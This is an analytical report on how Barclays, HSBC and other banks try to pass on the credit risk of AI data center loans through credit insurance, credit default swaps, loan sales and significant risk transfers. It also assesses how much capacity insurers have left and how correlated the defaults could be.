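An insider had complained to the PRA earlier in the year about total return swaps, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England Is Examining Whether Barclays Traders Misrepresented Private Credit Exposures* (2026). These contracts let a bank finance loans for a private credit fund and pass the loans' gains and losses to the fund for a fee.

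Banks divide their positions between a trading book, for assets they can sell in the market, and a banking book. Loans that are hard to sell normally belong in the banking book, where capital requirements are higher (Stenlund, 2026, *Nya orostecken från private credit*). The complaint alleges that Barclays put swaps tied to such loans in the trading book, which could understate their risk and reduce the capital it had to hold. It also alleges that the bank lacked the evidence PRA rules require for this treatment. Barclays' traders argued that they could treat the exposure as a traded position because they had hedged it with a matching swap.

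Barclays said it took its regulatory obligations seriously but would not discuss its contacts with regulators. The Bank of England declined to comment, and neither account describes any finding against Barclays. The amount in dispute is unclear. People cited by Stenlund put the bank's exposure through such swaps at several billion dollars, but that may include swaps the complaint doesn't challenge.

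Two weeks earlier, Dimauro (2026) reported in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* that the US Federal Reserve was also looking into how Barclays, Morgan Stanley and other banks valued private credit loans.

Nothing in these accounts connects either review to data center loans or to the talks with insurers. If the PRA made Barclays move the swaps to its banking book, the bank would probably need more capital for them, which would make capital relief on its other loans more valuable.

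## Whether insurers can supply the cover and pay the claims

Insurance can free capital for Barclays only if insurers have the capacity to cover its loans and could still pay claims after a bad year for AI companies. In late 2026, insurers looked well able to pay claims on the amounts Barclays was discussing, but several had little or no capacity left for data centers.

### Who sells the cover

Banks buy most of this insurance in a specialist market called credit and political risk insurance, much of which is in London. The same underwriters also cover losses from wars or from governments that seize a company's assets. In *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025*, Ashworth (2025) of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson (WTW) counted 75 insurers in this market, up from 67 a year earlier.

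Some of the sellers are large general insurers, and some are syndicates at Lloyd's, where investors put up capital for underwriters to use. Others are managing general agents, which choose the risks and sign the policies while other insurers supply the money.

The amount that one insurer takes on one loan is its "line". Insurers announce a maximum line, but they usually take much less. Ashworth says that an insurer that only ever takes $30 million or $50 million doesn't need a theoretical capability of $150 million. If each insurer took $30 million to $50 million, a bank would need six to ten of them to cover $300 million of a $500 million loan.

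Each insurer then usually passes on part of its risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. In a quota share, the reinsurer receives a fixed percentage of the premiums on a whole group of policies and pays the same percentage of the claims. In an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only the part of the insurer's losses above an agreed amount.

Reinsurance can make the risk look more widely spread than it is. Suppose ten insurers each insure $30 million of the same loan and pass half of that to reinsurers. If one reinsurer takes a fifth of what each insurer passes on, it takes $3 million from each, or $30 million in total. That reinsurer is then as exposed to the borrower as each insurer was before buying reinsurance, though it may never have dealt with the bank.

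### How an insurer sets its limits

An insurer's limit for a single borrower depends on how much it could lose on one default without badly damaging its results. Project finance complicates this because every data center has its own borrowing company, so a careful insurer would add up its policies on projects that rely on the same tenant or guarantor.

It also limits the length of its policies. During a five-year policy, the insurer can't raise the price or drop the borrower, because a policy that allowed either would not earn the bank capital relief. Reinsurers may also refuse to share in very long policies.

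The sector limit matters most for Barclays. Suppose an insurer is willing to have $3 billion of loan cover outstanding, with no more than 10% of it in data centers. It can write ten data center policies of $30 million each, but must turn down an eleventh, however good the loan. If the insurer's total capacity grows by 10%, its data center limit rises by only $30 million, enough for one more policy.

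An insurer regains room under its limit when a loan is repaid or a policy ends. A developer that refinances as soon as its building opens would free some of that room early, but one that can't refinance would keep using it.

### The Willis survey of May 2026

A Willis survey released in May 2026 found that credit insurers had taken on more data center debt. Several providers of non-trade credit insurance, the kind Barclays would most likely need, told Willis they were close to their limits for the sector or "already full" on data centers, according to Claims Journal.

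The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal doesn't give the number of insurers Willis asked or the total cover they could still sell. If Willis asked about 75 insurers, as in 2025, "several" might be a small minority. But only some of those insurers cover large loans to private companies, and it would matter far more if the biggest of them had no more cover to sell than if a few small ones didn't.

A month earlier, another broker, Alex Wolfson of Marsh, had also said that insurers protecting lenders against default were starting to hit capacity limits, according to Recamara (2026), in *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*. Wolfson said this had led to work on excess-of-loss and portfolio policies for lenders, which would leave the bank with the first losses and so use less of the insurers' capacity. These policies would also complicate the capital treatment.

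Duarte and Baigorri wrote in October that some insurers had indicated their capacity was "close to being exhausted". Their report may repeat the Willis finding, since it came a day after the story that quoted the survey.

### Evidence that supply is growing

Other reports describe a market with plenty of money. Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in its outlook for 2026 that existing insurers had tried in 2025 to materially increase the amount they cover on a single risk, and that several new insurers had entered the market. Supply and demand were broadly balanced, though demand still exceeded capacity in some areas.

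New interest in credit among reinsurers had reached unprecedented levels over the previous two years, according to Marsh Re's *Global Specialties 2026 Market Update* (2026). The report attributed this partly to excess capital and partly to reinsurers' wish to depend less on natural catastrophe cover.

The most that all insurers together could theoretically cover on any one transaction had passed $4 billion for the first time, according to the broker Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026). That figure applies where the counterparty is a government or a state-controlled company. It is not the size of the whole market or the amount available for data centers.

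Gallagher describes capacity for private companies as "not far behind", but it counts capacity for non-trade loans separately because many insurers will cover less of a loan to build something than of a payment for goods. Like Ashworth's maximum lines, the $4 billion would be available only if every insurer committed as much as it says it can. A bank seeking cover on a loan to a data center company would probably find much less.

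Coface and Allianz said they had no concerns about capacity for data centers, according to Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (September 2026). Their answer is weak evidence about capacity for five-year construction loans, because the magazine was writing about many kinds of data center insurance and Coface mainly insures against unpaid invoices, which usually fall due within months.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because an insurer can have more capital than ever and still have reached its limit for data centers. That limit grows much more slowly than the demand for AI loans. Howden Re's "certain areas" could well include data centers, though it doesn't name them.

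Willis, Gallagher, Howden and Marsh are brokers, which earn money when clients buy insurance. A broker benefits from describing supply as plentiful, because clients won't pay for a search they expect to fail. It can also gain from warning of scarcity, which encourages clients to buy early. The Willis finding is somewhat more persuasive than a general statement that the market is healthy, because it concerns a specific obstacle to sales.

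Surplus capital has generally made the insurance cheaper. Gallagher reports that insurers' prices, measured as a share of the bank's margin on the loan, have often fallen well below historic levels. In the earlier example, a bank could afford to pay up to half its margin. ICISA (2026), the insurers' trade association, also reported falling prices and growing concern about insolvencies in its first-quarter survey.

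The price of insuring data center loans may not have fallen with other premiums. An insurer near its limit for these loans has no reason to sell its last $30 million of capacity cheaply, and one that has reached its limit won't sell more at its usual prices.

Insurers also prefer the safest loans. Howden Re notes that their focus on high-quality risks has led to overcapacity in parts of the market. This is a problem for Barclays, because insurance frees the most capital on loans with high risk weights. Cover would probably be easier to find for a building leased to Microsoft, where it might save little capital, than for a half-built campus leased to a young AI company.

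### Capacity compared with Barclays' need

If Barclays insured half of a $10 billion pool, it would have to find insurers to take on $5 billion of risk. The table compares this hypothetical figure with some real ones.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | Half of a $10 billion pool, as an illustration |
| More than $4 billion | Gallagher's maximum for one transaction with a government counterparty |
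| $7 billion | Credit insurance that 22 insurers agreed to provide to one lender in November 2026 |
| $28.2 billion | Cover on project finance that banks reported to IACPM for the end of 2024 |
| About $191 billion | All the cover that banks reported in the same survey |

Barclays' $5 billion would be less than 3% of all the cover in IACPM's survey but almost 18% of the cover on project finance, which is a large share for one bank and one industry.

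Insurers can provide $7 billion of cover to one lender, as they did for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. The IFC announced the deal on 30 November (Shalal, 2026, *World Bank's Private Sector Arm Sets Up $7 Billion Credit Facility*). The 22 insurers included Allianz Trade, Munich Re, The Hartford, Convex, Renaissance Re and Westfield, and each would cover about $318 million if they split the total equally. The IFC had arranged a similar $6 billion deal in February.

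The IFC's loans, however, are more diverse than Barclays' data center debt. They go to businesses in many developing countries, in industries from farming and tourism to health and energy, so a problem in one industry would affect only part of the pool. The IFC has also offered insurers such arrangements since 2017, so they have had years to see how its loans perform.

The amount each insurer will cover on a single loan would not be the main obstacle for Barclays. If its pool consisted of twenty $500 million loans and it insured half of each, it would need $250 million of cover per loan. At $30 million to $50 million per insurer, that would take five to nine insurers.

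It is harder to judge whether insurers can supply the total, because nobody has published their limits for the sector or how much of them they have used. As an invented example, suppose 40 insurers are willing to cover data center loans and each has a sector limit of $300 million. Together they could cover $12 billion, more than twice what Barclays needs. If they had already used 80% of their limits, only $2.4 billion would be left, less than half of what Barclays needs even if no other bank bought any.

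Other banks want the same cover. HSBC was in talks with insurers, although its chief financial officer, Pam Kaur, said the bank was "not a big player at all" in American data center lending. If HSBC was looking for cover, larger lenders in that market probably were too.

American banks could add much more demand for credit insurance. *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans* (Duarte and Johnson, 2026) reported in November that the insurance did not reduce these banks' capital requirements, but that they were increasingly buying it anyway to limit their exposure to certain borrowers or industries. Marsh was urging regulators to grant capital relief and hoped for an answer by the end of the year. If the regulators agreed, Barclays would compete for the same insurers with banks that lend far more to American data centers.

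Barclays might therefore get only part of the cover it wants, or get it in stages as insurers regain room under their limits. It could also offer insurers a mixture of data center loans and other loans, which would use less of their sector limits for each dollar covered. HSBC's talks had already moved toward such a mixture.

### Why many AI loans could default together

Insurers limit their exposure to a single sector because loans to separate companies can fail for the same reason. Todd Lynady of WTW told Global Trade Review that underwriters may spread their cover across borrowers and projects, with "a few hundred million here, a few hundred million there". But he thought the market was paying too little attention to the "stacking and clashing of risk".

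A small number of companies rent or use most of the large AI data centers, so one company's failure could affect many loans. Anthropic, for example, is the main tenant of the Nexus campus in Texas, will lease the chips in Broadcom's $63 billion deal and has a credit line from a group of banks that includes Barclays. An insurer that covered the debt in all three cases would have three different borrowers, but each loan would depend heavily on Anthropic. Google's backing for the Texas debt and Broadcom's support for the value of the chips would absorb some of the losses.

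Loans for data centers with different tenants can depend on the same income. Neoclouds earn their money from AI developers, which rely on paying customers and on investors who expect more customers. If businesses decided AI was worth less than they had expected, many developers could cut their spending on computing at about the same time.

Many of the loans also depend on the same kinds of chips. When a much better chip comes out, the rent that older ones can earn falls for every owner. This would most hurt lenders that hold chips as collateral.

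Most of the loans need refinancing, and the borrowers will seek it from the same banks and bond investors. If those lenders had just lost money on a badly run data center, they might refuse to refinance a well-run one, which could then default.

The Bank of England warned about this kind of spillover in late November 2026. Its Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, three times the more than $100 billion that the BIS reported for 2025. The warning covered the whole financial system, and Reuters doesn't connect it to Barclays' search for insurance.

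Joint defaults would also make each loss larger. A lender selling one data center can look for a buyer among other operators and investors, but if ten similar campuses are for sale during a slump, most of those buyers will be short of money or trying to sell their own.

Having hyperscalers as tenants makes it less likely that all the loans will default together. Microsoft and Google have large businesses besides AI, and a slump in AI would hurt their share prices long before it stopped them from paying rent. The risk of joint default is therefore greatest for loans that depend on neoclouds and young AI developers.

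### How joint defaults change an insurer's losses

A small invented example shows why this matters to an insurer. It covers $30 million on each of ten data center loans, and each loan has a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year. After recoveries, a default costs the insurer 40% of the covered amount, or $12 million. On average it loses $2.4 million a year:

10 loans × 2% × $12 million = $2.4 million

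The average default rate stays the same whether or not the loans tend to default together. The table shows how much else changes across three versions of the same portfolio. In the middle version, an AI slump happens once in twenty years on average. Each loan has a 30% chance of defaulting in a slump year and about a 0.5% chance in any other year, which still averages 2%.

| | Unrelated defaults | Occasional AI slump | All ten default together or not at all |
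|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Chance of a year without defaults | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of losing $36 million or more | 0.09% | 3.1% | 2% |
| Chance of losing $120 million | Almost zero | Almost zero | 2% |

The insurer would lose $36 million or more about once in 1,200 years if defaults were unrelated, but about once in 32 years with an occasional slump. If it charged 1.25% a year for this cover, it would collect $3.75 million a year in premiums. It would need almost ten years of premiums to recoup a $36 million loss and 32 years to recoup a $120 million loss.

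The insurer would also need much more cash than the amount of these losses, because if all ten loans defaulted, it could have to pay out $300 million before it received any recoveries.

Years without defaults are also more common when loans tend to default together, so five years without a claim is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the example, the insurer with the most dangerous portfolio has no defaults in 98% of years, compared with 82% for the insurer with unrelated loans.

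Howden Re reports that claims on American credit, surety and fidelity insurance, which it uses as a proxy for this market, came to 26% of premiums in the first half of 2025, less than half the 57% for major commercial insurance lines. There is reason for caution about these results, because they come from a period without an AI slump and from policies that mostly had nothing to do with data centers. *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025* (Simpson, 2026) reports that WTW's claims specialists already expected more claims over the following 12 to 24 months because of tighter credit.

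### Other ways insurers are exposed to data centers

Many insurers also cover the buildings. Investment in data centers could bring the industry $10 billion in new premiums in 2026, about twice what it earns from aviation, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*. A single site can contain $20 billion to $30 billion of insurable property, and some large insurers now offer up to a few billion dollars of cover for one risk.

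Some firms are active in both construction and credit insurance. Fidelis's head of construction told Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* that clients wanted to insure values of more than $10 billion, when construction cover usually topped out at $3 billion to $4 billion. Fidelis also appears in Gallagher's list of recent hires in credit and political risk insurance.

Property cover threatens loan insurance less than these sums suggest, because different events cause the claims. A storm or fire can destroy one campus but won't make tenants elsewhere stop paying, and a fall in demand for AI won't lead to property claims. Property insurance also protects credit insurers, since the payout after a fire can go toward rebuilding the data center or repaying the lenders.

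However, S&P Global Ratings expects insurers to be unable to cover the largest projects fully, which leaves owners with some of the losses. If a fire caused $10 billion of damage and the owner had only $4 billion of insurance, the project company might default, and the lenders would then claim on their credit insurance.

Insurers' investments are more likely to lose value when credit claims rise. Insurers keep much of their money in bonds and loans until they need it to pay claims, and some of that debt now finances data centers. An AI slump could reduce the value of those investments just as banks claim on their policies.

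The largest holders of such debt are mostly not the companies that insure bank loans. Insurers and reinsurers in the European Union held €515 billion of private credit in 2024, about 5% of their investments, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Insurance Brief*. Life insurers, which invest for decades to pay for pensions and life policies, held 57.5% of it, insurers that sell both life and other policies 23.2%, non-life insurers 14.6% and reinsurers 4.7%. These figures cover all private credit, so the amount in data centers must be smaller.

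Losses on data center bonds at a life insurer would hurt its policyholders and concern its regulator, but they usually wouldn't affect a bank that bought its credit policy from another insurer. They could affect the bank if both insurers belonged to the same group, although regulators generally require each insurance company to hold its own capital.

### The bond insurers of 2008

Insurers that guaranteed debt have failed before. Bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac began by guaranteeing American municipal bonds, which rarely default. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they also guaranteed securities backed by home loans. Each pooled loans to thousands of households, which seemed to make it safe, but house prices fell across the country and many of the loans defaulted at the same time.

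The bond insurers MBIA and Ambac lost their AAA ratings in 2008. In 2009 a regulator ordered a smaller rival, FGIC, to stop paying claims, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Banks that had relied on these insurers' guarantees lost money before any insurer missed a payment, because the guarantees lost value as the insurers weakened.

Rajat Rana, a lawyer who worked on cases arising from the 2008 crisis, said that tracking data center finance felt like "deja vu", according to Recamara. He was referring to the size of the deals and how little outsiders know about them, and was not predicting that credit insurers would fail.

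The usual reply is that the bond insurers did almost nothing except guarantee debt, while most of today's credit insurers also cover ships, factories, storms and much else. Credit is a small part of their business, and Howden Re says senior managers at insurance companies tend to see it as a niche.

Diversification helps protect an insurer, but not completely. AIG was one of the world's largest and most diversified insurers in 2008, and it still needed a government rescue after one of its units sold a huge amount of protection on mortgage securities relative to the unit's resources. Many of those contracts required AIG to hand over cash as the securities fell in value. A credit insurance policy normally pays only after the borrower misses a payment, so a fall in the market price of data center debt would not by itself force an insurer to pay out cash.

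### Whether insurers could pay Barclays

The amounts in Barclays' case look manageable. If insurers covered $5 billion of the debt, and every loan defaulted and cost them 40% of the covered amount, they would lose $2 billion. That is about twice the claims in the worst recent year of the Lloyd's Market Association's survey, and about 0.2% of the insurance industry's surplus capital, which Willis put at more than $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

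The industry's total capital overstates the protection, because only the insurers that had covered Barclays' loans would owe the bank the $2 billion. Some of them might be small specialists, and any of them could also have insured similar loans for HSBC and other banks. Nobody has published the total cover on AI loans, so we can't tell how large the claims would be if borrowers across the sector defaulted.

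In an assessment mainly of physical damage and lost business, S&P Global Ratings expected data center risks to have no near-term effect on insurers' ratings, because the amounts each insurer kept after reinsurance were relatively modest. S&P's *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) projected that reinsurers would remain resilient through 2026 and 2027 even as their profits declined.

The evidence suggests that most insurers would pay, unless they had insured far more AI debt than anyone has reported. But large claims would give them more reason to check closely whether the bank had met its obligations under the policy. The UK rules are more cautious about what a bank would recover from a failed insurer, setting the loss at 45% of the amount owed.

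Insurers are more likely to stop selling new cover than to fail to pay on existing policies. Howden Re warns that they could become less committed to credit insurance if losses exceeded expectations. Marsh Re thinks the greatest threat is a sharp rise in prices elsewhere in insurance, for example after a major hurricane, because reinsurers could move their capital there.

Barclays would keep the policies it had already signed, but it might not find insurers for its next loans. In the earlier illustration, a bank without new cover could make $3 billion of new loans instead of $4.3 billion.

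## Other ways banks pass on the risk of data center loans

A bank that can't find enough insurance can sell the loan, buy a credit default swap (CDS) or arrange a significant risk transfer (SRT).

### Selling the loan

Selling a loan removes the most risk. The buyer, usually another bank or an investment fund, pays cash immediately and receives all future interest and repayments, but also bears any later losses. The sale takes the whole loan out of the bank's risk-weighted assets, improves its leverage ratio and gives it money to lend again. Insurance only partly reduces risk-weighted assets and provides neither of the other two benefits.

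The bank also gives up the interest and its vote on any changes to the loan. Many loan agreements let the borrower object to a new lender, so the borrower may well find out that its bank wants to leave. A bank that hopes to run the borrower's next bond sale might prefer a participation, in which it stays the official lender and passes part of what it receives to an investor who put up the cash. The borrower doesn't have to know, but the investor depends on both the bank and the borrower for payment.

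Price was the main obstacle to selling these loans in 2026. One example is the $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, an Oracle-linked campus in New Mexico. 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, summarizes a Financial Times report that the banks' efforts to sell the loan more widely had stalled. Banks were quoting 89 to 91 cents per dollar of face value and had kept more Oracle-related debt than planned. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk in July.

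HSBC accepted an even lower price, about 85 cents on the dollar, for a $300 million position linked to another Oracle data center, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*. That data center is part of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI infrastructure across the United States.

A discount that large can use up more capital than the sale frees. Assuming a 100% risk weight and a 13.5% CET1 ratio, which are not HSBC's figures, selling a $300 million loan frees $40.5 million of capital. But selling it at 85 cents on the dollar loses $45 million, so the bank can lend slightly less than before. The sale lets the bank lend more only if the price is above 86.5 cents, or about 82 cents for an unfinished project with a 130% risk weight. This ignores tax and any loss the bank had already recorded. A bank might still sell below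 that price if it expected to lose more by waiting, or if it had too much debt that depended on Oracle.

ING and Société Générale were also seeking buyers for a combined total of up to $800 million of data center debt, some of it for Oracle-linked projects, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). In *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？*, 董 cites an August Financial Times report that large banks had spent months seeking buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle.

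The banks behind the $15 billion of Nexus loans in Texas hope to complete the planned bond sale soon after the borrower draws the money, according to the same article. But Google's backing takes effect only once the data center is finished. Until then, bond investors would bear the risk of delays and cost overruns, or the banks would if the bonds didn't sell.

Some banks took on less risk by guaranteeing only part of a financing. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs led a $5 billion financing in October for Volta, the company behind the Anthropic-backed project in Norway, but guaranteed only $1.3 billion of it. They offered to find buyers for the other $3.7 billion, a chip loan, without promising to take what they couldn't sell, according to 李 in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*. This limits a bank's future exposure but doesn't reduce the risk on loans it has already made, which Barclays was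 asking insurers about.

### Buying a credit default swap

A CDS is a traded contract that pays the buyer if a named company defaults. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, which traders quote in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount protected. If the company goes bankrupt or fails to pay its debts, the seller pays the difference between the face value of the company's bonds and their price after the default, which dealers set in an auction. If that price is 40 cents on the dollar, $100 million of protection pays $60 million.

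The sellers are mainly banks, hedge funds and other investors. They don't deposit the full amount at the start, but the two sides usually exchange collateral as the value of the contract changes. The collateral gives the buyer more security than an insurer's unsecured promise, but the buyer may have to hand over cash if the company's credit improves.

A CDS is simpler to use than a credit insurance policy. The bank doesn't have to show anyone the loan documents, ask permission to change the loan or prove that it lost money. It keeps its vote on the loan and doesn't have to tell the borrower about the swap. As with insurance, capital rules can let the bank replace the borrower's risk weight with the swap seller's if the contract matches the loan closely enough.

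The bank's reported profits may become less stable, however. The value of the CDS changes every day, while the bank usually carries the loan in its accounts at close to the amount it lent. If fears about the borrower ease, the bank can record a loss on the CDS with no matching gain on the loan.

### What CDS prices implied in October 2026

CDS protection on AI companies was at record prices when Barclays was talking to insurers. *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported five-year spreads on 15 October, two weeks before the Barclays story. The first column of figures comes from Reuters, and the other two are estimates that assume investors would recover 40% after a default.

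| Company | Five-year spread | Implied chance of default per year | Implied chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2.88% (288 basis points) | 4.8% | 22% |
| SoftBank | 4.24% | 7.1% | 31% |
| CoreWeave | More than 10% | At least 17% | At least 60% |
| Meta | A record, but much lower than Oracle's | Well under 4.8% | Well under 22% |

Reuters gave no number for Meta. It grouped the company with Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, whose spreads were also at records but much smaller than Oracle's.

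The estimates use a common approximation:

Chance of default per year ≈ spread / (1 − recovery rate)

It works because a seller needs to collect about as much as it expects to pay out. If Oracle has a 4.8% chance of defaulting in a year and a default would cost the seller $60 per $100 of bonds, the seller expects to pay $2.88 a year. At that rate, Oracle's chance of avoiding default for five years is 0.952⁵, or about 78%, so its chance of defaulting within five years is about 22%.

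The result for CoreWeave is close to that of an Economist article, quoted by Econbrowser, that put the company's implied chance of default within five years above 60%.

The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. Goldman Sachs strategists expected lenders to recover about 56 cents on the dollar from defaulted leveraged loans in 2027, according to 李. At a 56% recovery rate, a 10% spread implies a 23% chance of default per year and about 72% over five years. A higher recovery rate implies a higher chance of default because the same spread then covers a smaller loss.

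These probabilities are probably too high as forecasts. Sellers want extra pay for a risk that could hit many of their contracts at once, and a rush of buyers can push up the price even if the company's prospects haven't changed. DiMauro (2026) described such a rush for swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*.

At these prices, a CDS could cost more than a loan earned. In the earlier example, a bank with a 2.5% margin could afford to pay at most 1.25% a year for protection. Oracle's CDS spread exceeded the whole margin. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion chip loan paid a margin of 5.5 percentage points, about half the cost of a CDS on the company, though the loan had collateral and the CDS covered ordinary bonds.

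Credit insurance may have been much cheaper, since insurers usually set their price as a share of the loan's margin. But an insurer that watched the CDS market would have good reason to charge more to cover a loan that relied on Oracle or CoreWeave. It might also wonder why the bank wanted insurance instead of CDS.

### Why a CDS may not match a data center loan

The borrower on a construction loan is usually a project company, and traders don't normally offer a CDS on a company with one building and no widely traded bonds. The bank can buy protection on the tenant instead, but either could default without the other.

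Suppose a bank lends $500 million to a project company whose only tenant is Oracle, and buys $300 million of protection on Oracle at 2.88%. This invented example costs the bank $8.6 million a year, and it could end in several ways:

- Construction runs late, Oracle ends the lease and the project defaults. The bank loses $200 million. Oracle is still paying its own debts, so the CDS pays nothing.
- Oracle defaults and abandons the lease, and the bank again loses $200 million. If Oracle's bonds are worth 40 cents on the dollar, the CDS pays $180 million.
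- Oracle defaults but keeps the data center because it needs the computing power. The project goes on paying its lenders, and the CDS still pays $180 million.

A CDS on the tenant covers only one of the risks in a project loan. Tenant default may not be the main risk during construction, because an unfinished data center can fail for many reasons unrelated to the tenant's credit. The bank would also normally get no capital relief, because the rules require the protection to cover the borrower's default, and Oracle is the tenant, not the borrower.

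A CDS is a better, though imperfect, match for a credit line to the company itself. Standard contracts on American companies usually don't pay when lenders agree to reduce a debt to avoid a bankruptcy. Under the capital rules, banks can normally count at most 60% of the protection from such contracts. The most actively traded contracts also run for five years, which may not suit a loan with two or seven years left.

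Tenant swaps can still help a bank with many loans that depend on one company. A bank that has financed five campuses for Oracle, for example, could buy CDS on Oracle to offset part of its losses if the company failed, and leave the construction risks to insurers.

### How a significant risk transfer works

In an SRT, investors or insurers take part of the losses on a pool of loans that stays on the bank's books. The bank usually sells them credit-linked notes. Investors pay for the notes upfront and earn interest. Each loss on the pool reduces what they get back at the end, until nothing is left. The bank bears any further losses.

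Investors commonly cover the first 5% to 15% of a pool, according to now財經's *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險*. In October 2025, for instance, Morgan Stanley planned to buy about $750 million of cover on $6 billion of loans to private market funds, or 12.5%. Buyers of such notes usually include pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and hedge funds, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Plans SRT Tied to $6 Billion Private Market Loans* (2025).

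An SRT divides losses differently from credit insurance. For example, a bank with a $1 billion pool of loans could arrange an SRT in which investors cover the first 8% of losses, or buy insurance that pays 60% of every loss.

| Losses on the pool | SRT investors pay | Bank pays with the SRT | Insurers pay | Bank pays with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ($30 million) | $30 million | Nothing | $18 million | $12 million |
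| 12% ($120 million) | $80 million | $40 million | $72 million | $48 million |
| 20% ($200 million) | $80 million | $120 million | $120 million | $80 million |

The bank loses less with the SRT until losses reach about 13.3% of the pool, or $133 million. Beyond that point insurance is better, because the insurers keep paying 60 cents of each dollar lost, while the SRT investors have already lost all the money they put in.

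Losses of that size are quite possible in a pool of data center loans. If the $1 billion consisted of ten equal loans and the bank lost 40% of each loan that defaulted, one default would use up half the investors' money and a second would use up the rest. The bank would bear the whole loss from a third. SRTs work best on pools of hundreds or thousands of loans to unrelated companies, where losses are fairly predictable, and a bank with a handful of AI projects can't offer investors such a pool.

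The bank still manages the loans and deals with the clients, who may never learn of the transfer. But investors want information about the pool, and a $2 billion campus with one tenant is hard to disguise even if the bank leaves out its name.

### What an SRT does to capital

The rules treat the first losses as by far the riskiest part of a pool. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA PS 19/25* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the British rules, gives their risk weight as 1,250%. In the example, the first 8% of the pool is $80 million, and 1,250% of that is $1 billion. If the loans have a 100% weight, this equals the whole pool's risk-weighted assets, so investors might seem to have removed all of them.

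The bank must still assign a weight to the $920 million it keeps, however, and this can't be lower than 15%. The weight depends heavily on a number called p, which makes the total requirement higher after a transfer than the loans alone would justify. From January 2027, p can be as low as 0.5 under the UK's standardised formula. In this particular example, the formula gives the bank's remaining slice risk-weighted assets of about p times the pool's original total:

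0.5 × $1 billion = $500 million

Risk-weighted assets therefore fall by half. At a 13.5% CET1 ratio, the SRT frees $67.5 million of capital, compared with $40.5 million for the 60% insurance if the insurers have a 50% risk weight.

A data center pool might not qualify for such a low p, which depends partly on the number of loans in the pool. A&O Shearman notes that the new formula is less favorable for some pools with few loans. If p were 0.75, the SRT would free about $34 million, less than the insurance would. A bank could cover a thicker slice to reduce the weight on the rest, but it would have to pay investors for protection on a larger amount.

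The cost also depends on which loans are covered. The Spanish bank BBVA was completing an SRT on about €4 billion of loans to medium-sized companies at roughly 7.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to now財經. At that price, $80 million of protection would cost $5.8 million a year, excluding the benchmark rate, which the bank can roughly earn back on the investors' cash. The bank in the earlier example could afford $7.5 million a year to insure 60% of $1 billion in loans. But investors would probably want much more than BBVA was paying to take on the risk of a few large AI projects.

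Insurers can also provide this kind of protection. Since January 2026, British banks have been able to count an insurer's protection in an SRT even if the insurer deposits no money. The insurer needs a credit rating of at least A- when the deal begins and BBB- afterwards. The PRA regards such protection as complex and wants banks to discuss it with their supervisors early. The change could attract more insurers, though one that already has as much exposure to data centers as it wants is unlikely to take the first losses on a pool of data center loans.

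Barclays was at the front of a rise in corporate-loan SRTs among Europe's largest banks, according to Buttle (2026) in *Barclays, SocGen lead European banks to new corporate SRT highs*, so it probably didn't approach insurers because it was unfamiliar with SRTs. Its data center loans may have been too few or too large to make a good pool, but nobody has reported why it chose insurance, or whether it was considering an SRT on the same loans.

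### HSBC, Deutsche Bank and other SRT plans

Within about two months, HSBC explored several ways to reduce its risk. On 18 September 2026, 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* reported that the bank was in early talks with investors about an SRT on more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure. The size and other terms could still change. HSBC was still working on the deal at the end of October, when Duarte and Baigorri reported its separate talks with insurers about project finance loans. Those talks were also at an early stage and might not lead to any policies.

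HSBC's representative said its exposure to data centers was small. Pam Kaur, the chief financial officer, said the same of its business in Asia and told analysts that such lending was "not a significant part of our growth story". The exposure may well be small, but the bank was making a considerable effort to pass on the risk, and it sold one position at a 15% discount. Its managers may have been more worried about a few large loans than about the total.

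By mid-November, HSBC was also planning two SRTs on about $7 billion of loans to large companies in the United States and Asia. now財經 does not describe these as data center loans, so they are not evidence that the September plan for a data center SRT grew. It also does not mention that plan, and it is unclear whether HSBC completed the deal.

Less is known about Deutsche Bank, which had considered a risk transfer involving €2 billion of project finance loans, according to Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026). Beinsure doesn't say how many of the loans were for data centers, and considering a transfer doesn't mean the bank arranged one. BBVA was exploring a transfer on about $547 million of data center loans in November, according to EconoTimes. These loans may make up a quarter of a project finance portfolio that is also worth about €2 billion,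 but the two banks' plans are separate.

The American banks JPMorgan and Citigroup were also seeking investors in late November to take on part of the risk of AI loans, according to EconoTimes. The stated aim was to make room for more of these loans. EconoTimes doesn't give its source or say how large the deals might be.

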